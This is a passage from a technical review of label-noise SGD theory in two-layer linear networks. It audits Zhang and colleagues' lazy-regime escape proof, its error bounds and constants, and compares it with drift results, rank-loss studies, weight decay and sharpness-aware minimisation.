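3. Replace Azuma's inequality with Freedman's, a version that uses the variance of the steps, and apply it to the decaying sum of kicks. The exponent is then roughly √m/(4σ²ηd), or 2,500 in the example, and it grows with the width. A union bound over all neurons and steps needs only about 30.
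4. Show that the slow movement of the input weights doesn't gradually push the output weights away from zero.

The fourth step is the hard one. As the input weights change, some of the kicks leak into the directions without a restoring force. The random part of this leak is small and adds up to at most about 0.03 over T₁ steps. But there may also be a systematic part, which a worst-case bound can't control because the small pushes would add up to more than 1,000 if they all had the same sign.

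The slow path in Damian and colleagues' analysis suggests that the systematic part does no harm. They show that label noise SGD behaves like gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty on its curvature. For small step sizes in the linear network, the penalty is proportional to the sum of ||w_i||² + d·a_i² over all neurons. The systematic part would therefore push the output weights towards zero too, shrinking them by a fraction of about ½η²σ²d per step, which is d times the rate for the input weights.

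Their theorem doesn't prove this for the escape problem. Its bounds hide factors that grow with the number of weights, and here that number goes to infinity with the width. It also assumes a fixed limit on how fast the output can change with the weights, which a product of two layers satisfies only while the weights in both stay bounded.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides some support. They trained their linear network with label noise switched on and off every 5,000 steps. The input weights shrank only while the noise was on, and the output weights oscillated near zero under the noise without drifting away.

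## From one step to every neuron: the counting argument and its limits

If the output weights stay small, each step of label noise SGD has at least a one-in-four chance of reducing a neuron's layer imbalance by η²σ²/16 or more. In the second half of their proof, Zhang and colleagues count how often this happens in T₁ steps and conclude that no neuron can still be near its starting weights. The counting needs only small repairs, but it shows that the first neuron moves away from its starting weights in time, while the theorem covers every neuron. The neurons that start with the shortest input weights are the last to move away, and the proof does not account for them.

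### The proof by contradiction

Suppose that neuron i stays within 1/√m of its starting weights for all T₁ steps. Call a step a *large drop* if it lowers the neuron's imbalance by at least η²σ²/16. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Each step is a large drop with probability at least ¼, so the expected number of large drops is at least T₁/4.
2. By Chernoff's inequality, the probability of fewer than T₁/8 large drops is at most (2/e)^(T₁/8).
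3. With T₁/8 large drops, the imbalance falls by at least 3√(log m)/√m.
4. Steps that raise the imbalance are rare, so a net fall of at least 2√2·√(log m)/√m remains.
5. The final output weight satisfies a_i² ≤ 1/√m, so the squared norm of w_i must itself have fallen by at least 2√(log m)/√m.
6. Dividing by the sum of the starting and final norms gives the fall in the norm. Starting norms are almost certainly at most √(2 log m), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the norm has fallen by more than 1/√m.
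7. By the triangle inequality, a vector cannot lose more length than the distance it moves. The neuron has therefore moved more than 1/√m, which contradicts the assumption.

Chernoff's inequality limits how far a sum of independent yes-or-no variables can fall below its mean. If the mean is μ and t is less than μ, the probability that the sum is at most t is no more than

e^(−μ) (eμ/t)^t

Setting μ = T₁/4 and t = T₁/8 gives e^(−T₁/4) (2e)^(T₁/8), which equals (2/e)^(T₁/8). (Zhang and colleagues print the condition as t > μ, which is a misprint.)

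This covers one neuron. A union bound over all m neurons multiplies the failure probability by m. The published proof leaves out this factor, but the omission is harmless because the failure probability is around e^(−45,000,000) for 10,000 neurons and 1.2 billion steps. The proof also relies on T₁ being much larger than m. The theorem's conditions don't guarantee this, but the stability limit on the step size does.

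### Counting steps that depend on one another

Zhang and colleagues treat the large drops as independent events because each step draws a new input. But whether an input causes a large drop also depends on w_i, a_i and the residual, which all depend on earlier steps. For example, a large drop is less likely if past kicks have made a_i unusually large.

The counting argument still works because it needs only a lower bound, here 0.25, on the probability of a large drop at each step given the past. Suppose this probability is 0.4 after some histories and 0.3 after others. Whenever a large drop occurs, we draw a separate random number and count the step with probability 0.25/0.4 in the first case and 0.25/0.3 in the second. Each step then has probability exactly 0.25 of being counted, whatever happened before, so whether one step is counted is independent of whether the others are. There are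 at least as many large drops as counted steps, so applying Chernoff's inequality to the counted steps gives a lower bound on the number of large drops that holds with high probability.

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) uses this kind of comparison, called a coupling, to prove Chernoff bounds for "almost independent" variables. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) notes that the same situation is common in randomised search, where each round succeeds with at least some fixed probability regardless of earlier rounds. *Faster Dynamic (Δ+1)-Coloring Against Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) gives an explicit bound. If the conditional probabilities sum to at least μ, the probability of at most μ/2 successes is at most exp(−μ/8). For the escape theorem, this bound is exp(−T₁/32), which is slightly weaker than (2/e)^(T₁/8) but still negligible.

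The lower bound must hold after every possible history. *On Distributed Colouring of Hyperbolic Random Graphs* (2025) identifies an earlier proof that fails to meet this requirement. In that proof, the vertices of a graph pick colours at random, and each is assumed to have a small chance of staying uncoloured whatever happens to the others. But if a vertex stays uncoloured because it picked the same colour as a neighbour, that neighbour is certain to stay uncoloured too.

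The escape proof has a related problem because it conditions every probability on all output weights staying small for the full T₁ steps. Whether they stay small depends on inputs that SGD has not yet drawn, so this conditioning changes the distribution of the next input.

A lemma in *Query Lower Bounds for Correlation Clustering under Memory Constraints* (2026) suggests a way around this. It bounds the probability that a count reaches some threshold, and it requires the conditional bound only while the count is below that threshold. Once the count reaches the threshold, the proof replaces the original variables with independent ones.

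For the escape theorem, we follow the real training run while the network is lazy and the output weights are small. If either condition fails, we replace the remaining steps with independent coin tosses that succeed with probability ¼. The combined sequence meets the requirement after every history, so it almost certainly contains at least T₁/8 successes. If neither condition fails, every success is a large drop in the real run.

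### Growth steps and the final division

Step 4 of the proof has two weaknesses. One is that Zhang and colleagues bound the probability that a step raises the imbalance, multiply by T₁, and treat the result as a limit on the actual number of such steps, when it only bounds the expected number. Chernoff's upper-tail inequality fixes this by showing that the actual number is almost certainly less than twice that bound.

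The size of the increases is harder to control. The one-step lemma bounds each increase only by η² times an unspecified constant. Even if this constant were just 100, with d = 100 and σ = 1 the proof would need more than about 10⁵¹ neurons for the increases to be negligible. The actual effect is tiny at ordinary widths. For a typical neuron in a network of 10,000 hidden neurons, the steps that raise the imbalance cancel less than 0.1% of the reduction from the other steps.

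Step 6 contains an arithmetic error. The starting and final norms can both be close to √(2 log m), so their sum can be close to 2√(2 log m). Zhang and colleagues bound the sum by √(2 log m) + 1/√m, which in effect leaves out one of the norms. The correct sum guarantees that the norm falls by only 0.71/√m, which is not enough for a contradiction. Raising the constant in T₁ from 384 to 512 fixes the argument at ordinary widths. At the enormous widths that satisfy the theorem's conditions, 384 is enough because the bounds in steps 4 and 5 are loose enough to make up for the missing factor.

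### From the first neuron to the last

The bounds on the output weights and on a single step hold only while the network is lazy, so once the first neuron leaves the lazy regime, they no longer hold for any neuron. Provided the output weights stay small until then, the counting argument therefore proves that *some* neuron leaves within T₁ steps, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that *all* of them do.

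Much of the argument for one neuron doesn't involve the rest of the network. The formula for the change in imbalance is exact at every step, and the inner product w_i·x depends only on neuron i and the input. Whatever the network's output, label noise makes the squared residual r² ≥ σ² with probability at least 1/2. The other neurons matter because they help determine the residual, which affects whether the output weight a_i stays small. A proof that covers every neuron must therefore show that the output weights stay small even after some neurons have left the lazy regime.

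The repair sketched earlier for the output weights does not yet do this, because it ends the analysis at the first departure, but it could probably be extended. Among 10,000 neurons in 100 dimensions, starting norms typically range from about 0.75 to 1.27. By the drift estimate, the neuron with the largest starting norm crosses the 0.01 threshold after about 1.6 million steps, and the neuron with the smallest crosses it after about 2.7 million. At 2.7 million steps, the neuron with the largest starting norm has moved about 0.017.

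If no neuron has moved farther than that, the singular values of W, which start near 10, have changed by at most 1.7, so about two thirds of the force pulling the output weights back remains. An extended proof could stop the analysis when some neuron has moved 2/√m instead of 1/√m. It would then need both upper and lower bounds on shrinking to show that the last neuron crosses 1/√m before any neuron reaches 2/√m.

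It would also need a shorter time than T₁ at this width, because the neurons lose most of their length within T₁ steps and the restoring force weakens with the square of that length. It would still have to rule out a slow push on the output weights, the hardest part of the original repair.

Even a complete proof of this kind would bound only the first step at which each neuron is outside the threshold, its first exit time. It would not rule out a later return, but an early return is unlikely in practice because the shrinking continues. After another 2 million steps, a neuron of norm 1 that has just crossed the threshold would be about 0.02 from its start.

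### The numbers for 10,000 neurons

With m = 10,000, η = 0.0001 and σ = 1, the formula for T₁ gives 1.17 billion steps. The drift estimates are much shorter, at 2 million steps for a neuron of norm 1 to cross the threshold and 100 million for it to lose 39% of its norm.

The formula exceeds the estimated crossing time by a factor of 583, which comes from four simplifications in the proof:

| Simplification | Factor |
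|---|---|
| It relies on only a quarter of the steps | 4 |
| It credits each of these with a drop of η²σ²/16, when the average step achieves about η²σ² | 16 |
| It requires only half the expected number of large drops | 2 |
| It allows for starting norms as large as √(2 log m), or 4.3 | 4.6 |

The third factor could be almost 1. The proof requires only 146 million counted drops in 1.17 billion steps, while the expected number is 291 million, with a standard deviation of about 15,000.

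T₁ is also almost 12 times as long as the 100 million steps in which a neuron loses 39% of its norm. The ratio of these two times is

384 √(log m) / √m

which does not depend on the step size or the noise. It falls below 1 only when the network has more than about 2 million neurons. In narrower networks, T₁ is longer than the time in which label noise substantially changes the neurons and the kernel, so the theorem does not show that escape comes before these larger changes. At a width of 2.15 million, where the two times are equal, each is about 4.6 trillion steps if ηm = 1.

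Experiments also suggest that T₁ is very conservative. Zhang and colleagues follow the individual neurons of their linear network for 100,000 steps and observe both the shrinking and the later alignment with the target. If σ = 1, the stability limit on η makes T₁ longer than 100,000 steps for any network with more than about 64 neurons.

### The shortest neurons leave last

Label noise reduces a neuron's squared norm by about the same fraction at every step, so short neurons lose less length per step than long ones. A neuron that starts with norm s needs about

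2/(s σ²η²√m) steps

to lose a length of 1/√m, provided s is well above 1/√m. With half the norm, a neuron takes twice as long to leave.

Long neurons leave the lazy regime first, but the published proof treats them as the slowest. It uses the same large drop in squared norm for every neuron, whatever its length. A long neuron must lose more squared norm than a short one to shrink by the same length, so in the proof it takes longer. The factor √(log m) in T₁ comes from allowing the long neurons this extra time, though the short neurons are the last to leave and get none.

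The claim that large drops have a probability of at least ¼ also fails for neurons with small norms. With normally distributed inputs and a negligible output weight, the one-step argument gives ¼ only if the neuron's norm is at least about 0.37. In 100 dimensions, all 10,000 neurons almost certainly start above this threshold, but in 10 dimensions about seven start below it.

A neuron that starts with norm below 1/√m cannot leave by shrinking, because even shrinking to zero would move it less than the threshold. It would have to grow or turn. Early in training, however, these movements are much smaller than the threshold, because the neuron's output weight is small and slight changes to the network are enough to fit the data.

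How many neurons start this short depends strongly on the input dimension d. The probability that a random vector has norm below a small value s is proportional to s^d. For m neurons with the standard starting weights, the expected number with norm below 1/√m is

- about 0.8√m for d = 1;
- about 1 for d = 2, at every width;
- about 2/m for d = 4.

In one dimension, about 80 of 10,000 neurons are therefore stuck, and wider networks have more of them. In two dimensions, there is a 63% chance that at least one neuron is stuck, however wide the network is. In three dimensions, the chance is about 1.4/√m, which is too large for a theorem with failure probability O(1/m). The chance first becomes small enough in four dimensions.

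The next table gives the same count for 10,000 neurons, along with the typical norm of the shortest neuron and the time it takes to leave when η = 0.0001 and σ = 1. Like the earlier drift estimates, these times assume that r² averages σ², and the actual times would be two to three times shorter.

| Input dimension | Expected number with norm below 0.01 | Typical smallest norm | Steps until the shortest neuron leaves |
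|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.0001 | cannot leave by shrinking |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | may be unable to leave by shrinking |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 25 million |
| 10 | negligible | 0.30 | 7 million |
| 100 | negligible | 0.75 | 2.7 million |

In 4 or more dimensions, the neuron with the smallest starting norm among 10,000 leaves the lazy regime well before T₁. But the smallest starting norm shrinks to zero as the width m grows, roughly in proportion to m^(−1/d). The last neuron therefore takes longer to leave than a typical one by a factor that grows like m^(1/d), whereas T₁ exceeds the typical time by a factor that grows only like √(log m). In any fixed dimension, T₁ is too short for the last neuron once the network is wide enough. By the drift estimate, this happens at about 10³¹ neurons for d = 10 and about 10³⁵³ for d = 100.

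The theorem requires even larger widths than these. For d = 100, its conditions on the width and step size require around 10⁷⁴⁰ neurons. Among that many neurons, the smallest initial norm is typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the neuron with that norm needs about 5,000 times T₁ steps to leave. So in 100 dimensions, the claim that *all* neurons leave within T₁ steps appears to be false at every width the theorem covers. The neurons that take longer are a vanishingly small fraction of the total, so the claim can still hold for nearly all neurons.

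One way to correct the statement is to let the time depend on the shortest neuron, which multiplies the time by about m^(1/d) for fixed d above 2. Another is to require the input dimension to grow with the width. If d is at least log m (9.2 for 10,000 neurons), the smallest starting norm typically stays above about 0.2 at every width. By the drift estimate, every neuron then leaves within about 10/(σ²η²√m) steps, without the factor √(log m).

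## What neurons do after they leave

When the neurons of a wide linear network first leave the lazy regime, they have hardly changed. At a width of 10,000, each is about 1% shorter than at the start. Label noise keeps acting on them, and for small step sizes, a general theory of SGD near zero loss predicts where they go.

### Fast fluctuation and slow drift

A wide network can fit its training labels exactly with infinitely many settings of its weights, which together form the zero-loss set. In the two-layer linear network, if the training inputs span the input space, this set contains every W and a with Wᵀa = θ*. The loss gradient pushes the weights back if they move off the set, but it is zero everywhere on the set, so the weights can move along it without resistance or any change in the network's outputs on the training data.

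The smallest example is again a single neuron with input weight w and output weight a, trained on the input 1 with label 0. The line a = 0 lies in its zero-loss set, and w gives the position along that line. Label noise SGD then works as follows:

1. Each step kicks a by ±ησw, and the loss pulls a back by a fraction ηw². The two effects balance when a has a variance of about ησ²/2.
2. The same steps move w by −ηa²w on average, because the fresh noise is independent of a and averages out.
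3. Substituting the variance of a gives an average movement of −½η²σ²w per step.

With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the output weight fluctuates by about 0.2, and the effect of each random perturbation fades within about 10 steps. The input weight shrinks by 0.5% per step, so it takes about 200 steps to lose most of its length. Reducing η widens the gap between these timescales, because the first scales as 1/η and the second as 1/η².

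In larger networks, the fluctuation also determines the direction of the drift. It raises the average loss most where the loss curves most sharply. The increase is about (ησ²/4) times the trace of the loss's second-derivative matrix, the sum of its curvatures in all directions. The weights slowly descend this extra loss, so they drift towards flatter parts of the zero-loss set.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues proved the first result of this kind in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019). It covers networks of any width and depth whose outputs have bounded derivatives up to third order. A zero-loss point attracts label noise SGD if and only if it is a local minimum, within the zero-loss set, of the squared norm of the output's gradient, averaged over the training inputs. This average is the mean of the tangent kernel K(x, x), and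 at zero loss it equals the trace of the loss's Hessian.

They also tested the drift by recovering a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. Training error fell quickly to zero with or without label noise. Test error levelled off at a high value without noise, but with noise it kept falling to zero, over a time proportional to 1/η².

The proof covers only about η^(−1.6) steps of the drift, during which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4. That distance is too short for the neurons to leave the lazy regime. If every neuron moves 1/√m, the matrix W moves a total distance of 1 at any width, whereas η^0.4 goes to zero as the step size does.

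Damian and colleagues extended the analysis by restarting it from a sequence of reference points. They proved that label noise SGD comes close to a stationary point of the penalised loss, but their theorem does not describe the path SGD takes.

### The limit theorem

Li and colleagues describe the whole path SGD takes when its steps are small. They track the point that gradient descent with infinitely small steps would reach from the current weights, rather than the weights. Ordinary descent on the loss does not move this point, so its path shows only the slow motion.

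Their theorem runs SGD for T/η² steps and lets η go to zero with the network held fixed. For label noise, the weights then converge in distribution to Y(T), where Y starts at the zero-loss point that noiseless training would reach and follows

dY/dt = −(σ²/4) P ∇(trace)

Here P keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the zero-loss set. Although each step is random, the limiting path is deterministic. This is specific to label noise, which at zero loss moves the weights only perpendicular to the set. Independent noise on every weight would add a random walk along the set.

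The theorem applies to the two-layer linear network if θ* is not zero and the training inputs span the input space. It then implies that, at a fixed width, every neuron that starts well above the threshold length leaves the lazy regime in about the time given by the drift estimate, with probability tending to 1 as η goes to zero. It does not establish how small η must be for a given width. The escape theorem of Zhang and colleagues is meant to give explicit conditions and an explicit number of steps.

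### The path of the linear network

For isotropic training inputs, meaning that the average of xxᵀ is the identity, the trace is

||W||² + d||a||²

where ||W||² is the sum of the neurons' squared norms. This is the penalty that appeared in the proposed repair of the escape proof. Descending it moves w_i by −½η²σ²w_i per step and a_i by −½η²σ²d·a_i.

The projection P adds a correction that keeps the network's map at θ*. It has the form a_i v for the input weights and w_i·v for the output weight, with the same small vector v for all neurons. The correction changes ||w_i||² and a_i² by equal amounts, so it cancels in the layer imbalance, which changes per step by

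−η²σ² (||w_i||² − d a_i²)

This is exactly the average that follows from the imbalance identity, so the two approaches predict the same rate of shrinking.

The calculation also shows why both layers must train. If the output weights are fixed, the gradient of the output with respect to w_i is a_i x, so the trace is d||a||² for any input weights. Since the trace is constant, label noise causes no drift. Blanc and colleagues similarly report that the effect disappears in ReLU networks when only one layer is trained.

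The drift ends at the smallest trace compatible with Wᵀa = θ*, which is 2√d·||θ*||. At that minimum, every neuron points along the target or directly against it:

w_i = √d · a_i · θ*/||θ*||

The table shows the drift for 10,000 neurons in 100 dimensions, with η = 0.0001, σ = 1 and a target of norm 0.1. Like the earlier drift estimates, it assumes that r² averages σ², so the actual early shrinking is up to twice as fast.

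| Steps | Typical neuron length | Share of squared length along the target | Average kernel K(x, x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 10,100 |
| 2 million | 0.99 | 1% | 9,800 |
| 100 million | 0.61 | 1% | 3,700 |
| 500 million | 0.08 | 2% | 69 |
| 1 billion | 0.012 | 69% | 2.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.010 | over 99% | 2.0 |

The same drift causes two stages. At first the neurons shrink almost equally in every direction. Their components along the target direction stop shrinking once any further shrinkage would keep the network from fitting θ*. Their other components continue to decay, so the neurons turn towards the target.

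The first exit happens after about 2 million steps, long before any of this. The theorem guarantees escape within 1.17 billion steps, by which time most of this has already happened. About 92% of a typical neuron's squared length should then lie along the target, and a network of this width would have left the lazy regime by any of the usual criteria.

The drift is feature learning in a strong sense, since the kernel gives all directions nearly equal weight at first but gives the target direction d + 1 = 101 times as much weight as any other by the end.

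The drift does not favor solutions with few active neurons, because multiplying W and a by the same m-by-m rotation matrix mixes the neurons' weights without changing the output or the trace. Each neuron ends with a length roughly proportional to its starting component along the target.

These numbers are predictions for small steps in a fixed network. The conditions of the escape theorem allow the width to grow as the step size shrinks, but Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover that case.

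### An earlier escape result for sparse targets

Li and colleagues' result on sparse targets also proves that the model escapes the lazy regime, because it holds even when the model starts there. The model is a linear predictor with coefficients u_j² − v_j², and the labels come from a vector w* with only κ of its d entries nonzero.

For inputs with entries ±1, the trace is 4 times the sum of u_j² + v_j². The smallest u_j² + v_j² that produces a given coefficient is the coefficient's absolute value. The drift therefore minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, a standard way to find sparse solutions. Li and colleagues prove that the drift reaches the minimising solution and that this solution is w* when the number of examples n is at least of order κ ln d. The hardest step is showing that the path converges, because the stationary points lie where some weights are zero, and the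 equation for the drift breaks down there.

The linearised model does much worse. With normally distributed inputs and a starting output of zero, its expected squared error is at least

(1 − n/d) ||w*||²

for any schedule of step sizes and any number of steps. With 200 examples in 1,000 dimensions, it misses at least 80% of the target's squared norm. If five coefficients are nonzero, κ ln d is only about 35, though the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant.

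This result concerns the final predictor and does not bound how long any one weight stays near its starting value. It guarantees that a suitable T and a small enough η exist, but does not give their values. The model also has no hidden neurons with shared input vectors. Each coefficient has its own two weights, whereas in a fully connected network every neuron responds to all d inputs and the output weights link the neurons' updates.

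The benefit of leaving the lazy regime for sparse targets does not carry over to the fully connected linear network when there are fewer examples (n) than input dimensions (d). Every update to a neuron's input weights is a multiple of a training input, so the part of those weights outside the span of the training inputs keeps its random starting value, which is unrelated to the target. For normally distributed inputs, the expected squared error is then at least (1 − n/d)||θ*||², the same bound as for the linearised model, however long label noise acts.

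### Loss of rank

When all neurons line up with the target, W has rank one. Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion studied this loss of rank in two-layer linear networks with any number of outputs in *SGD vs GD* (2024). Zhang and colleagues say theirs is, to their knowledge, the first detailed theory of label noise SGD with two or more trained layers, but Varre and colleagues had already analysed both layers training together.

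Their main result concerns a determinant. For one output, put the output weights beside W as an extra column, giving an m-by-(d + 1) matrix Θ. An SGD step multiplies Θ on the right by a matrix whose determinant is 1 − η²r²||x||². The determinant of ΘᵀΘ is therefore multiplied by

(1 − η²r²||x||²)²

If training takes infinitely small steps without noise, the determinant stays constant, so a network that starts with full rank keeps it. Label noise makes the determinant decay exponentially, at a rate of about 2dη²σ² per step. For 10,000 neurons, d = 100 and the usual η and σ, the determinant falls by a factor of e every 500,000 steps. Without label noise, it falls by only about 0.02% over all of training, because the residuals vanish.

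However, a falling determinant is weak evidence of falling rank. When the neurons first leave the lazy regime, after about 2 million steps, the determinant has dropped to about 1/55 of its starting value, although every singular value of W is only 1% smaller. The determinant multiplies many small changes together, so it falls sharply even when all the neurons shrink equally. As Varre and colleagues acknowledge, a determinant that tends to zero shows only that at least one singular value does. The determinant is also uninformative for networks with d or fewer neurons, where it is zero from the start.

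Varre and colleagues therefore derived equations for the individual singular values of W with a single output. In these equations, one term pushes the singular values apart and a random multiplicative term pulls them towards zero. Together they should remove the singular values that the target does not need, but the equations have not been solved in general. The small-step drift gives a simpler picture for isotropic inputs, in which the squares of d − 1 of the d singular values decay by a fraction η²σ² per step.

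How far the rank falls depends on the target. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a linear network with two square layers and residual connections to reproduce its input from noisy labels. To do this, the product of the two effective layers must equal the identity, so neither can lose rank. With equal noise on all outputs, the penalty is smallest when both are orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1.

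In runs with 16 dimensions, batches of 64 and 2 million steps, the learned layers were nearly orthogonal for all 16 random seeds. If the noise differs between outputs, the predicted singular values of the first layer are the fourth roots of the noise variances, so an output with 16 times the noise variance corresponds to a singular value twice as large. The trained networks also closely matched this prediction. Arditi and colleagues calculate the minimum of the penalty but do not prove that SGD reaches it.

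Rank can also fall in sudden jumps. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs*, trained deep linear networks with weight decay to complete a 2-by-2 matrix from three of its entries. Gradient descent almost always settled on a rank-two solution. SGD with a large step size and strong weight decay could jump from there to rank one, and all their four-layer networks did so in a reasonable time. These jumps need weight decay and large steps, which the drift from label noise does not.

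Noise matters less in a network that starts with small, balanced weights, because the network is already in the rich regime and has no large initial imbalance for noise to remove. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) study networks that start this way in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. In these networks, gradient descent learns the singular values of the target one after another, largest first. The paper's equations assume that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target. In the experiments, SGD took longer than gradient descent to learn each singular value but learned them in the same order. With label noise, the learned values kept fluctuating around the target values.

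### Phase II in the analysis of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues divide training into Phase I, in which the neurons shrink, and Phase II, in which they align with the target and the network converges. Phase II begins when every ||w_i|| and every |a_i| is at most √η. In this phase, Zhang and colleagues replace label noise SGD with ordinary gradient descent.

The first of two lemmas states that after

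T₂ = ln(1/η)/||θ*|| steps

the cosine of the angle between each neuron and the target, ignoring sign, is at least 1 − O(√η ln(1/η)). The argument treats the network's map as negligible compared with θ*. Each step then adds ηa_iθ* to the input weights and η(θ*·w_i) to the output weight. The combination of the two that grows fastest does so by a fraction η||θ*|| per step, and it points along the target.

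The stated time T₂ is too short by a factor of 1/η. With η = 0.0001 and ||θ*|| = 0.1, T₂ is 92 steps, and the growing part increases by only 0.1% in that time. The proof uses the exponential of ηT₂ times a fixed matrix, so ηT₂ must be large, and T₂ should be about 920,000 steps.

Even with the longer time, the lemma holds only if the width is limited. If 10,000 neurons start Phase II with random directions and both weights of size 0.01, each needs to grow only about 10% along the target before the network fits it. By then the typical cosine has risen only from 0.10 to 0.14, and the gradient vanishes. With 100 neurons, each must grow much more, and the typical cosine reaches about 0.95.

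Gradient descent cannot finish the alignment because, with small steps, it barely changes the neurons' components perpendicular to the target. Label noise shrinks those components, so Phase II would work better if the noise stayed on.

The second lemma assumes perfect alignment and states that gradient descent brings the network's map within O(η ln(1/η)) of θ* in a further

ln(1/η)/(η||θ*||²) steps,

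or about 9 million in the example. Here the proof uses ||θ*||² where the actual rate of convergence depends on ||W||², which may be much smaller at first. Both lemmas also need a lower bound on the weights. If all weights are zero, the network satisfies the condition for Phase II, but every gradient is zero and it never learns anything.

Zhang and colleagues also do not show that label noise SGD reaches the start of Phase II. They show only that the average squared norm becomes small in a three-state model where the output weights do not learn. In the small-step drift, the neurons' root-mean-square length ends at √η in the running example, so some neurons end above it. The network's average map also stays at θ*, so it is never negligible. The lemmas describe learning from small weights better than what happens after escape.

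### Experiments with label noise

The synthetic runs of Zhang and colleagues use the same network, data model and algorithm as the theorem, so they are its closest test. The average neuron norm falls first, then the average inner product w_i·θ* rises quickly. When the noise was alternated on and off, the norm fell only while it was on, which directly supports noise as the cause of the fall.

The inner product is an imperfect measure of alignment because it also rises when a neuron grows without turning. In the small-step drift, the inner product's typical size would fall, from 0.01 to 0.001 in the running example. The observed rise therefore suggests that the network did not stay close to zero loss while its neurons shrank. The runs support the two-phase description but do not test the theorem's formula. Testing it would require measuring each neuron's first exit time at several widths, step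 sizes and noise levels and comparing the results with T₁.

The WideResNet runs test the broader claim that label noise takes a realistic network out of the lazy regime. The loss curves diverged from those of the linearised model only with label noise. Zhang and colleagues used only 64 CIFAR-10 images because the resources needed to compute the kernel grow with the square of the number of examples. The theorem does not apply to these networks, which are deep and nonlinear and trained by gradient descent on all the images at once.

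In the ResNet-18 runs, label noise raised test accuracy by around 1.5%, and the networks trained with it kept more of their accuracy after pruning. The runs lasted 160 epochs with a step size of 0.1.

These runs do not test whether neurons leave the lazy regime, because nothing shows that the networks started in it or how far their neurons moved. They also used no weight decay. Label noise shrinks weights much as weight decay does, so part of the gain may come from regularisation that ordinary training would already include.

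Damian and colleagues ran a better test of the drift itself. They started ResNet-18 from weights that fit all the CIFAR-10 training labels but generalised poorly. One set of weights came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The other came from a network that had first memorised random labels, and had 48% test accuracy.

Ordinary SGD would stay at either point, but SGD with a label-flipping probability of 0.2 left both. From the first point, it matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD started from random weights, and from the second, it came within 1% of that accuracy. Test accuracy rose as the trace fell, which is consistent with a drift towards flatter solutions but does not show that flatness caused the improvement. The 48% network had already learned random labels before the test began, so its recovery shows that label noise can improve a poor solution, but not that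 it can take a network out of the lazy regime.

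## Other ways out of the lazy regime

Label noise shrinks the neurons of a wide network slowly, by only a tiny fraction per step. Weight decay, sharpness-aware minimisation and large steps also shrink neurons, often much faster. Other methods make the neurons turn or grow instead. A network can learn features even if many of its neurons do not.

### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets its strength. A neuron's squared norm then falls by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step, compared with η²σ² under label noise. The two rates are equal when

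λ = ησ²/2

With η = 0.0001 and σ = 1, this decay is very weak, at 0.00005. Under weight decay of strength λ, a neuron of norm 1 leaves the lazy regime, as Zhang and colleagues define it, after about 1/(ηλ√m) steps. With 10,000 neurons and λ = 0.001, weight decay takes about 100,000 steps and label noise about 2 million. The gap grows with width because η must shrink as the network widens, and the label noise rate scales with η² rather than η. With a million neurons and ηm = 1, weight decay takes about a million steps and label noise about 2 billion.

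Weight decay also shrinks a neuron's whole weight vector, including any part outside the span of the training inputs, which label noise cannot change. However, the network then no longer fits its labels exactly. In the linear network with isotropic inputs, weight decay shortens the learned map θ by λ, for example from 0.1 to 0.099 when λ = 0.001.

In a nonlinear network, weight decay can also start feature learning without relying on this shrinkage. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new examples. At first only the output weights learn, using the hidden neurons' random features. Without weight decay, a wide enough network can fit the labels this way, after which the hidden neurons receive no gradient. Weight decay stops the output weights slightly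 short of a perfect fit. The small remaining residual points towards the labels, so it keeps pushing the hidden neurons in a consistent direction, whereas the residual from label noise averages to zero.

For small λ, Tian finds that this push is proportional to λ and inversely proportional to the width. Doubling the number of neurons halves it, and at infinite width it vanishes and the network stays lazy. The push on each neuron initially depends only on that neuron's own activations and the labels. Each neuron therefore learns independently, by increasing

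½ ||Yᵀφ(Xw)||²

where X holds the training inputs, Y the labels with their average subtracted, and w the neuron's input weights. This quantity is large when the neuron's activations correlate strongly with the labels.

Tian tested the effect on addition modulo 71, with 2,048 hidden neurons and 40% of the 5,041 possible sums as training data. With weight decay of λ = 0.0002, the output weights changed first, then the hidden neurons, and the network eventually generalised. With λ = 0, it never generalised. The hidden neurons can also receive a useful gradient without weight decay if the output weights start very small. This gradient arrives early in training, before the output weights have fitted the labels. Tian found that starting the output weights at zero sped up feature learning.

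### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill on the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiments with SAM in place of label noise. In the linear network, the average neuron norm again fell before the alignment with the target rose. In the WideResNet runs on 64 images, the loss curves diverged from those of the linearised model under SAM but stayed close to them under gradient descent.

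This evidence is purely experimental, since Zhang and colleagues prove no theorem about SAM. The WideResNet comparison has the same weakness as the label-noise comparison, because the linearised model was trained without SAM.

A rough calculation for the linear network agrees with the observed shrinking. Near a perfect fit, the uphill move creates a residual of about ρ√K(x, x), which does not fade as training continues. The move also changes the two layers by different amounts, so the first-order terms in the layer imbalance no longer cancel. For small steps and small output weights, a neuron's squared norm falls by a fraction of about 2ηρ² per step, as it would under weight decay with λ = ρ². With η = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.05, the shrinking is 50 times as fast as with label noise at σ = 1.

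### Steps above the stability limit

When η is above the limit of 2/K, each lazy training step on a single example overshoots the label by more than the last. Training need not diverge, because in wide networks the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel can fall until training is stable again, as Lewkowycz and colleagues showed. They named this process the catapult mechanism. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) builds on this finding.

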